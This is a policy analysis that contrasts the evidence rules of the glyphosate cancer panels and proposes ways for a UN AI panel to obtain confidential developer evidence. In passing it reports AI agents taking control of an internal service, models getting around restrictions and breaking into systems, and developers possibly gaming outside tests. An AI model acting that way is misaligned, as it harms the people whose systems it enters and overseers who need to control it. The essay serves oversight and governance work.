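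The IARC group could use only publicly available government reports and studies that a journal had published or accepted. A company that wanted IARC to consider a study therefore had to make it public. IARC's monograph describes the evidence and lists the sources, so readers can look up what the group read.

Everyone who attends must declare their interests, and IARC publishes the relevant ones. A scientist with a conflict of interest can attend as an invited specialist but cannot help decide the classification. Companies may send observers, as Monsanto did, but observers have no say in the decision.

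IARC's rule did not completely exclude company studies. Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues defend the European Union's more reassuring assessment in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (2017). They point out that IARC relied on public summaries of the companies' animal studies by JMPR and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), while EU assessors had the full reports and more studies. Some of the tumour findings that led IARC to call the animal evidence "sufficient" came from those summaries. IARC's group also had a new journal article with data from 14 company studies, but found that it gave too little detail on, for example, statistical methods and the animals' survival.

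### How JMPR reaches a verdict

JMPR has two groups of experts. The WHO group works out how much of a pesticide people can safely eat every day, and the FAO group estimates how much remains on food. Governments use the results to agree on pesticide limits for food in international trade.

JMPR's staff announce which pesticides it will review and ask for data. The manufacturer sends full reports of its studies, many of them unpublished. An expert reads these alongside published research and drafts an evaluation, which a second expert reviews before the whole group discusses it. According to ISAAA's *Glyphosate Unlikely Carcinogenic to Humans, Says Joint WHO/FAO Committee Report* (2016), the 2016 meeting lasted from 9 to 13 May, and a summary came out on 16 May. JMPR later publishes a longer evaluation with the main results of each company study and its own interpretation of them. The evaluation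 does not include the studies themselves, so readers cannot read the unpublished ones.

JMPR had access to company files, but after IARC's classification, a WHO task force found that IARC had used published studies that JMPR had not considered. The task force recommended a new review. WHO (2016) reports that JMPR then took account of IARC's classification and examined a large number of studies on *genotoxicity*, which is damage to DNA or chromosomes that can lead to cancer.

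JMPR's experts serve as individuals and declare their interests to WHO, but their independence was still disputed. The chair and co-chair in 2016 held posts in the International Life Sciences Institute, a research organisation that had taken money from Monsanto. The campaign group GMWatch called JMPR's verdict "fatally undermined" by conflicts of interest. IARC faced a similar complaint because one of its invited specialists soon took paid work for law firms suing Monsanto. Such ties are a bigger problem for JMPR, because readers cannot see the studies and have to trust the experts' account of them.

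### Two different questions

IARC assesses *hazard*, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer, while JMPR assesses *risk*, meaning how likely it is to do so at the doses people eat. IARC puts tobacco smoking and processed meat in the same top category because the evidence for both is strong, although smoking is far more dangerous. The IARC rules in force in 2015 describe its evaluations as qualitative judgements, which other authorities use to assess risk.

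The two verdicts on glyphosate could both be right, since a substance can be capable of causing cancer but unlikely to do so at the doses found in food. JMPR itself could not exclude that very high doses cause cancer in mice. *WHO/FAO committee JMPR re-assesses glyphosate*, from Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR, presents JMPR's conclusion as contrary to IARC's, but GMWatch correctly argues that the two do not conflict.

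IARC also considered workers who spray weedkiller and the commercial products they use, which contain chemicals besides glyphosate. JMPR considered residues in food. Because the panels differed in these ways as well as in their evidence rules, comparing their conclusions cannot show how much the rules mattered.

But the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) disagreed with IARC even though it addressed roughly the same question. In *Glyphosate*, a November 2015 announcement, EFSA called the chemical unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. In *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019), a General Court case about access to EFSA's evidence, both sides agreed that the difference came from unpublished studies IARC had not seen. EFSA had called these studies only "one of the reasons" in its own press release.

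A 2022 workshop paper, *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, attributes the split mainly to how the agencies read the animal studies. Suppose researchers give four groups of 50 mice equally spaced doses, starting at zero, and find 0, 0, 1 and 3 tumours. A *trend test* checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises, and chance would produce a trend this strong about 2% of the time. A *pairwise test* compares one dose group with the untreated mice. For the highest dose, chance would produce a gap this large about 12% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant.

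IARC gave weight to positive trends. The EPA and EFSA discounted some of them, partly because the pairwise tests were not significant, although under the EPA's own guidelines a significant result in either test is enough to rule out chance. Tarazona and colleagues also doubted the trends, partly because the increases were inconsistent between studies and sexes and appeared only at very high doses. Two panels with the same files could still disagree about such results.

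### Benbrook's count of the tests

Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, compared the genotoxicity tests behind IARC's verdict with those behind the EPA's verdict that glyphosate is "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". Benbrook did not study JMPR, but the EPA, like JMPR, relies heavily on companies' unpublished studies. The table shows his counts by type of test, covering pure glyphosate, commercial weedkillers and a substance that glyphosate breaks down into.

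| Type of test | Company tests | Positive | Published tests | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations in bacteria | 51 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Direct DNA damage | 2 | 0 | 68 | 59 |
| Chromosome fragments in living mammals | 29 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Other | 13 | 0 | 27 | 19 |
| All | 95 | 1 (1%) | 122 | 89 (73%) |

The two bodies had read different evidence. The EPA cited only 51 of the 118 tests in IARC's main tables and gave little weight to 24 of those because they used commercial products. That left 27 of the 118 (23%). IARC did not consider about 100 company tests. Benbrook gives inconsistent figures for these, reporting 95 tests with 1 positive result in one place and 109 tests with 7 positive results in another, but most were negative by either count.

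The gap between the 1% of company tests and the 73% of published tests that came out positive is partly due to the choice of tests. More than half of the companies' tests looked for mutations in bacteria, which glyphosate hardly ever causes. More than half of the published tests looked for direct DNA damage, where positive results were common. If the companies' tests had come out positive as often as published tests of the same type, about 33 of the 95 (34%) would have been positive. By this rough calculation, the choice of tests explains about half of the gap.

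Several things could explain the rest. Academics may be less likely to publish negative results, although 27% of the published tests were negative. Company laboratories sometimes count a positive result as negative because the dose was excessive or otherwise killed the cells. That can be right, but Benbrook notes that outsiders generally do not know how regulators check it. He also questions why companies ran so many bacterial tests when the EPA requires only one for a pesticide's active ingredient. Some tests were repeated because different manufacturers needed their own data, but these tests are also cheap and add to the number of reassuring results.

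A simple count gives good and bad tests equal weight, and one study can contribute several tests. Benbrook also calls a test positive if a single dose has a statistically significant effect. With five independent comparisons and a 5% chance of a false positive in each, a harmless substance would test positive about 23% of the time. This could explain some of the published positives, but probably not a rate of 73%.

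The EPA did not change its position. Its reply to public comments, *Glyphosate* (Perron, 2020), treats Benbrook's article as a review that yielded one older study worth re-examining. The EPA gives tests in living animals more weight than tests in cells, and thinks there is enough evidence that the damage seen in cells does not occur in living animals. It also objects that many studies of commercial weedkillers did not measure the dose of glyphosate or identify the other ingredients.

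Benbrook discloses that since 2016 he has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate. The journal sent his paper to ten reviewers instead of the usual two to four, and one recommended rejection. His counts are still useful because readers can check them against the EPA and IARC tables they come from. Benbrook also concedes that IARC would probably not have called glyphosate a probable carcinogen if it had limited its scope as the EPA and EFSA did.

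### How Europe opened the company studies

In March 2016, four members of the European Parliament asked EFSA for the studies behind its verdict. Their request eventually covered 75 unpublished studies. In December, EFSA released the raw data and tables of results but withheld the methods and discussion sections, saying their release could harm the companies' commercial interests. EFSA argued that outsiders could check its work without those sections. IARC's difficulty with the journal article suggests they could not, because tumour tables are hard to interpret without the details of the experiment.

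The politicians sued over 12 long-term studies in rats and mice. On 7 March 2019, the General Court annulled EFSA's refusal to release the withheld sections. EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information that "relates to emissions into the environment", so companies' commercial interests cannot justify keeping it secret. The court decided that such information includes studies of how a pesticide affects people's health, even those done in a laboratory. Agence Europe's *EFSA should have published toxicity and carcinogenicity studies of glyphosate* describes a second ruling that day, in favour of a man who had asked in 2014 for two studies EFSA used to set the safe daily intake.

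These rulings came after the EU had renewed glyphosate's approval in December 2017. They also depend on a special rule for emissions, so they would probably not help anyone who wants an AI developer's test records.

The EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 in June 2019, and it has applied since March 2021. When a company applies for approval of a pesticide or another regulated food product, EFSA now publishes the supporting studies early in the assessment, without waiting for anyone to request them. The company can ask to keep certain details secret, such as its manufacturing process, but must show that disclosing them could significantly harm it. Competitors can read the studies but cannot simply use them to get their own products approved.

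Companies and laboratories must also notify EFSA of studies for an application before the work starts. If a company leaves out a study it notified, or includes one it did not, it needs a valid reason or its application can be delayed. EFSA therefore has a list it can use to check for missing results, as the FDA did for antidepressants. In exceptional cases, the European Commission can ask EFSA to commission its own studies.

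### A published review with hidden authors

Some of the best-known public evidence on glyphosate also turned out to be less independent than it looked. In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review concluding that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". In 2017, court cases made internal Monsanto documents public. California Insider's *Journal retracts paper often cited in saying Roundup ingredient glyphosate is safe* quotes a 2015 email in which an employee suggested that Monsanto write parts of a new paper and said outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review the same way.

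The journal retracted the review in late 2025, eight years after the documents came out, as Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports. The food-policy researcher Marion Nestle (2026) lists some of the editor's reasons: it was unclear which parts Monsanto's employees had written, and the named authors might have received undisclosed payments. The editor also objected that the conclusions about cancer rested only on unpublished Monsanto studies, but took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

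In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) call for the journal to reverse the retraction. Some of them work for companies or consultancies.

The retraction provides little evidence about glyphosate itself and may have little practical effect. According to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025), the EPA said its next assessment would not rely on the review. Melanie Kah of the University of Auckland, in the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, also expects little effect, because regulators have hundreds of experimental studies. But for 25 years the review met the basic test of a rule that allows only public evidence, because anyone could obtain it. Readers could see its claims but could not check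 who had written it or whether the underlying studies supported its conclusions.

### What each rule costs

A panel that uses only public evidence can miss data that would change its result. Much of the evidence about glyphosate and cancer in people concerns non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells. When IARC met in 2015, researchers on a large US government study of farm workers had newer, unpublished results. They published these in 2018, and the EPA added them to its combined estimate. The earlier estimate was a 27% higher risk of the disease in people exposed to glyphosate, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 59%. With the new results, the estimated increase fell to 14%, with a range from 13% lower to 50% higher, so it was no longer statistically significant.

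Aaron Blair, who chaired IARC's group, had worked on the farm study and knew of the unpublished results. He later agreed under oath that they would have changed IARC's analysis. IARC's rule therefore excluded reassuring evidence from government scientists as well as from companies. But the rule also lets anyone who disagrees with IARC read the studies it used and try to show where it went wrong, as several critics have done.

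A confidential panel can use unpublished company studies, but outsiders cannot easily find its mistakes. It took almost three years and a lawsuit to establish that the public could read the methods of 12 animal studies that EFSA had relied on. A confidential panel can also overlook public research, as JMPR did before 2016.

Publishing the company studies removes much of this conflict. IARC (2019) has revised its rules to accept a wider range of sources, provided they are public, so it can in principle use the full reports that EFSA now publishes. The main drawback is that companies lose some commercial secrecy. This works for pesticides because people can do little harm with a report on tumours in rats. An AI panel would still have to leave out transcripts that are too dangerous to publish, or ask readers to trust its account of them.

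## Proposals to give international panels confidential access

The UN Panel could not simply copy JMPR's method, because it has no power to demand company files and no rules for keeping them confidential. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the Panel, asks for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and lets the Panel set up working groups and "consult informally with external experts". It does not mention developers' data, oblige governments to help the Panel obtain it, or require members to keep information confidential. It does encourage the private sector to donate to the Panel, with contributions made public.

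The resolution does not stop the Panel from asking developers for confidential access. Members could talk to a developer's researchers under the clause on informal consultation, and perhaps read a document the company offered. But an unpublished file is hard to describe as "existing research", and a General Assembly resolution cannot compel a private company to do anything. The Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms in a review at its session beginning in September 2027. Even with a wider mandate, the Panel would have a right to see companies' files only if national laws or a treaty granted it.

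### What the Panel has asked for so far

Yoshua Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June 2026 that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI might set up a way to consult experts and stakeholders beyond its members, according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). In its July report, the Panel called structured dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical". It found the existing forums "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and suggested a permanent one at the UN. This is the closest it came to seeking evidence from companies, and its next steps do not include a request for access.

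When the report came out, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to analyse models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role and would politicise its work. A reporter from Canada's CBC asked whether technology companies and governments seemed willing to work with the Panel. In the UN transcript, the co-chairs answer by discussing what governments and citizens can do, and do not name any company that has agreed to help.

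The panels' caution about regulation makes sense, but a panel can state what evidence it needs for its own work without recommending policy to governments.

In its September brief on the Hugging Face attack, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relied on disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research. The Panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. That is a good argument for pooling records, but the brief makes no recommendations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres went a little further. According to dpa-AFX, he encouraged experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to engage with the Panel's work, and noted a call for states to explore an international institution able to "enable verification".

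### Regular meetings with companies

Before the Panel existed, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended that a committee of 15–20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government write the annual report. A separate industry council, with members from large and small companies, would meet at least three times a year and comment on the draft. Morse and colleagues thought industry staff might share more in conversation if the meetings were regular.

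The General Assembly adopted neither the industry council nor the ban on members with industry ties. The council would have been inexpensive, and it could have told the experts about forthcoming research or mistakes in a draft. But the experts could not have checked what the council told them.

The proposal would also have let a council of 40 governments change the report's wording by a two-thirds vote. That would make it harder to keep evidence confidential, because governments would probably want to see it before voting on a sentence that depended on it.

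In a 2024 paper, researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford suggested that the UN cover AI broadly while an independent group of scientists assessed the risks of advanced models. Confidential access would suit the independent group better, since many members of a UN body that also covers farming and schools would not need developers' secrets.

### Reading documents on the company's premises

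A panel could send a few vetted people to read a developer's records in the company's own offices. They would agree beforehand on what they could see, take notes under supervision and leave the documents behind. Charnock and colleagues, whose proposal concerns embedded evaluators rather than international panels, suggest that a company could also keep visitors away from unrelated work, limit what they take offsite, and require a waiting period before they join a competitor.

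Readers with confidential access could find out how many biology tests a company had run before release, and whether the system card left out worrying results. They could not be sure that the files were complete. The break-ins of 2026 showed that a company's incident records can also omit events that nobody has noticed.

The value of confidential access depends heavily on which documents a panel requests. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel's brief treated a failure of corporate oversight as a fault in the model. In their view, OpenAI's agents did what anyone should expect of a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. Settling this disagreement would require both transcripts and the staff messages and approvals that explain, for example, why hacking tests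 resumed two days after agents had taken control of an internal service.

Confidential access would mainly require skilled people's time. Three readers spending two weeks at each of five companies would use 30 person-weeks before writing anything. Most UN Panel members already attended two or three of its meetings a week while drafting the July report, so the readers would probably have to be paid staff. METR and a few other evaluators have done similar work for their own reports, but no international AI panel seems to have tried it.

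### A questionnaire with private answers

Sending every developer the same questions takes fewer resources, and both METR and the OECD have done it. An international panel could ask for exact figures in confidence and publish only totals or ranges. It might ask how many times in the past year a model got around a restriction during internal use, or what share of dangerous-capability tests the developer had left out of its system cards.

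Companies need not even show the panel their individual numbers. Suppose developers A, B and C had 4, 11 and 6 such incidents. With a method called *secret sharing*, each splits its number into three random parts that add up to it:

| | Part sent to A | Part sent to B | Part sent to C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's incidents | 19 | −8 | −7 | 4 |
| B's incidents | −5 | 12 | 4 | 11 |
| C's incidents | 10 | 3 | −7 | 6 |
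| Total each company reports | 24 | 7 | −10 | 21 |

Each company adds up the parts it holds and reports only that total. The three totals add up to 21, the true number of incidents, but none of them reveals how many any one company had.

The arithmetic keeps each company's number secret, but it cannot show whether a company entered a false one. If B enters 2 instead of 11, the result is 12 and nobody can tell that it is wrong. Two companies working together can also subtract their own numbers from the total and learn the third's. The companies would also need to agree on what counts as an incident, which might take longer than building the software. A total would still help assessors who now have no count of near misses.

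### Sending tests for someone else to run

Panel members could write their own test questions and have a developer or a national institute run them on models the panel cannot access. The panel would fix the scoring rule in advance and receive the scores. Using the same questions and scoring rule for every company would let the panel compare unreleased models for the first time. A rough comparison would not need many questions. On a 200-question test, a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

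If the developer runs the test, its staff see the questions and could train a later model on them. They could also choose a weak harness or submit a less capable model. A national institute is a safer choice, but it needs the developer's permission, and its contract may prevent it from sharing the scores.

In the closest precedent, the 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenya's institute designed tasks and others seem to have run the models. A UN version would stretch the Panel's mandate, because designing a test produces new research. The Panel could avoid this problem if institutes ran the tests and published the results, which it could then cite like any other study.

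### Software that protects both sides' secrets

Outside testers also have secrets, mainly their test questions. In a 2025 paper on external evaluation, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne call this the problem of *mutual privacy* and argue that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. Trager also co-wrote the Oxford proposal for the UN.

One solution is a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner. A test in an enclave could work as follows:

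1. The developer and the tester both inspect the program that will run the test and agree on what it may output.
2. The chip produces a signed statement, called an *attestation*, showing that it is running exactly that program.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. Each releases its key only after checking the attestation.
4. The program runs the test inside the enclave and outputs only the agreed result, such as a score.

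The enclave keeps the weights hidden from the tester and the questions hidden from the developer. The attestation shows which program ran, but not whether the developer supplied its strongest model. To check that, the tester would need a digital fingerprint of the weights the company uses and some reason to trust that fingerprint. The agreed output also limits what anyone can learn. If only a score leaves the enclave, the tester can't read the answers and notice that the model was cheating.

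The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. According to a 2025 paper by Kendrea Beers and Helen Toner, the pilot used harmless stand-ins for the model and the questions, so it showed that the procedure can work but not how well it would protect a frontier model. A large model would need many linked chips with this feature, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from earlier kinds of enclave. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which might be difficult for a panel with Chinese and Russian members if the chips are American.

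Similar software lets outsiders analyze a company's records. A researcher writes an analysis using made-up data, the company checks that the analysis would not reveal anything sensitive, and the software then runs it on the real data. OpenMined has used this approach to study social-media recommendation systems. An international panel could use it to measure how often a certain kind of misuse appears in a chatbot's logs, without reading anyone's conversations. The company would still control which logs the software searched.

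### The EU's scientific panel

The scientific panel that advises the EU's AI Office comes closest to having the access that the UN Panel lacks. Under the AI Act, its members must be independent of AI developers, publish their interests and keep what they learn confidential. If they need information from a developer, they can send the Commission a reasoned request, and the Commission may then legally require the developer to provide it. They can also send the AI Office a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.

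Under this arrangement, the experts decide what they need to know and an authority that can impose fines asks for it, so a developer cannot just ignore a question it dislikes. The weakness is the word "may", which lets the Commission decline a request, for instance to avoid a quarrel with a company or the American government. It is not publicly clear whether the scientific panel prompted any of the Commission's requests of August 2026.

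The UN Panel cannot use this power, because a request must serve the EU panel's own tasks, which concern the enforcement of the Act, and confidentiality rules cover the answers. But a government could create a similar arrangement for international use. Its law could let the UN Panel put a question to a national regulator, which would collect answers from developers and publish a summary without trade secrets. The Panel could then cite the summary without needing to hold the developers' files.

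### How weapons inspectors keep secrets

Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention must protect business secrets because they visit private chemical plants as well as government sites. Every member of the inspectorate signs a secrecy agreement that continues for five years after they leave. If one country accuses another of cheating and demands an inspection, the inspected country may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers or admit only certain inspectors to a room. It must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

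The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its standard agreement lets a country keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, provided that inspectors can return and examine it again. This rule would suit AI developers, and a second group of readers could use it to check the first group's conclusions. Countries can also reject a proposed inspector, but if repeated refusals would obstruct inspections, the matter can go to the IAEA's board.

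These rules work partly because governments accepted them by treaty. Inspectors also answer a narrower question than a scientific panel does. The agency can report whether any nuclear material is missing without publishing its files, but a panel judging how dangerous an AI model is would need to explain its answer, and the explanation might reveal confidential information. An AI panel could borrow more from the inspectorates if it limited confidential work to questions with short answers, such as whether a company had reported every test it ran for a particular danger.

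### Spies, rival states and host companies

Developers have good reason to fear espionage. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Model weights and training methods would be valuable to any country with an AI industry. The UN Panel has two members from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. They serve as individuals, but a developer might doubt that members could refuse demands from their own governments. American export rules can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export.

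Excluding some members from confidential work would conflict with how the UN Panel operates. Bengio told the General Assembly that members had unanimously agreed to give one another full access to every working group's drafts and meetings. If only some members had seen the evidence, the others would have to approve conclusions they could not check. Governments whose scientists had been excluded might reject those conclusions, and the Panel would lose much of the value of having 40 members from around the world.

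The risk of confidential access depends on what panel members see. A panel does not need model weights or working attack methods. A list of tests with dates and pass marks would help a foreign competitor very little, so members from rival states could probably read it together. If a panel needed something more sensitive, it could rely on a separate team of evaluators, provided it had the right to question them about their methods.

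Security rules are less effective at preventing capture by the host company. Readers who return to the same offices every year may come to like the staff and adopt their view of what counts as a serious problem. Maria Ressa told the General Assembly that the Panel had felt the pull of governments and of a "heavily industry-funded field". Joëlle Barral, the Panel member who works for Google DeepMind, should not read a competitor's files and probably should not assess her employer's.

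A panel could send different readers on each visit, refuse money from the companies it examines, and publish a list of every document it requested but did not receive. Its members would still feel pressure to stay on good terms with a company that can end the visits, as METR and Redwood's investigators admitted feeling at OpenAI.

### Trusting what readers cannot see

Confidential access would also make a panel's report harder to criticise. Tucker and colleagues dispute the claim in the Panel's brief that some OpenAI agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" to help the group. They argue that the agents' messages only show what output was plausible given the training data and the context, and are not evidence of intention. Outsiders can debate this interpretation because METR and Redwood published some of the messages. If the Panel had read them confidentially and published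 only its conclusion, critics could not have checked that conclusion against the messages.

They are also concerned about the Panel's own "structural opacity." Confidential evidence would strengthen that complaint, even if the people who read it did excellent work.

One reply is that readers already have to trust people who see more than they do, including METR and the developers, and that a panel's account would at least come from a group no company had selected. This is a fair argument for confidential access, but only as an addition to public evidence. The panel should mark each claim that depends on confidential material, explain what its reviewers saw and publish any disagreement among them. It should avoid basing a main conclusion on such a claim alone.

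Ressa described the July report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to agree on every finding. Confidential evidence might raise or lower that minimum level of concern. If it showed that a published warning was exaggerated, the panel would need to be as willing to report that as to report a hidden danger.

### When a company says no

Every design except the EU's depends on the company's consent. Developers with good records have more reason to agree than those with poor records, so the companies that take part may look better than the industry as a whole. Suppose three of five developers grant access and have had 2, 3 and 4 serious incidents, while the two that refuse have had 12 each. A panel could accurately report an average of 3 for the participants, but the average for all five would be 6.6.

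Publishing the names of companies that refuse access would put some pressure on them. This would work best on developers that have promised openness or want government contracts, and less well on a company that already publishes little without losing anything as a result. Governments could apply more pressure by buying only from developers that cooperate. Because this could exclude small developers that cannot afford to host visitors, the condition should apply only to the largest companies.

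### Public evidence with a grade for each claim

A panel could avoid all these difficulties by using only public evidence and labeling each important claim to show how far outsiders have checked it. Four labels would cover most cases.

| Label | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Outsiders ran the test and got a similar result | GPT-6 Astra's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| Tested with special access | An outside body ran the test, but ordinary customers could not repeat it | Mythos Preview's success in the UK institute's simulated network attack |
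| Records seen | Outsiders examined company records that readers cannot see | METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's research has become |
| Company's word | No outsider has confirmed the claim | Google's statement that AI generates 75% of its new code |

The label belongs to the claim, not to the organisation, because one company's reports can contain claims in all four groups.

A label should not serve as an estimate of how likely a claim is to be true. A company's admission that its model broke into someone's systems may rest on the company's word and still be quite believable, because it is embarrassing. Under a system that NATO countries use, intelligence analysts rate the reliability of a source from A to F and, separately, the credibility of the information from 1 to 6. An AI panel could similarly state its confidence in a claim beside the label.

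Grading would cost little and fit the UN Panel's current mandate, and it could be done in time for the Panel's 2027 report. It would also give developers a reason to allow more checking, because a company that wants governments to believe a reassuring result could get that result a better label by letting an outsider repeat the test.

However, a panel can't grade evidence it has never seen. Perfect labels in the July 2026 report would not have revealed the break-ins that were still secret or undiscovered. To make such gaps visible, the Panel could list important questions that public evidence does not answer and name whoever probably holds each answer. It could send the same questions to every large developer a few months before each report, then publish the replies and name the developers that did not respond.
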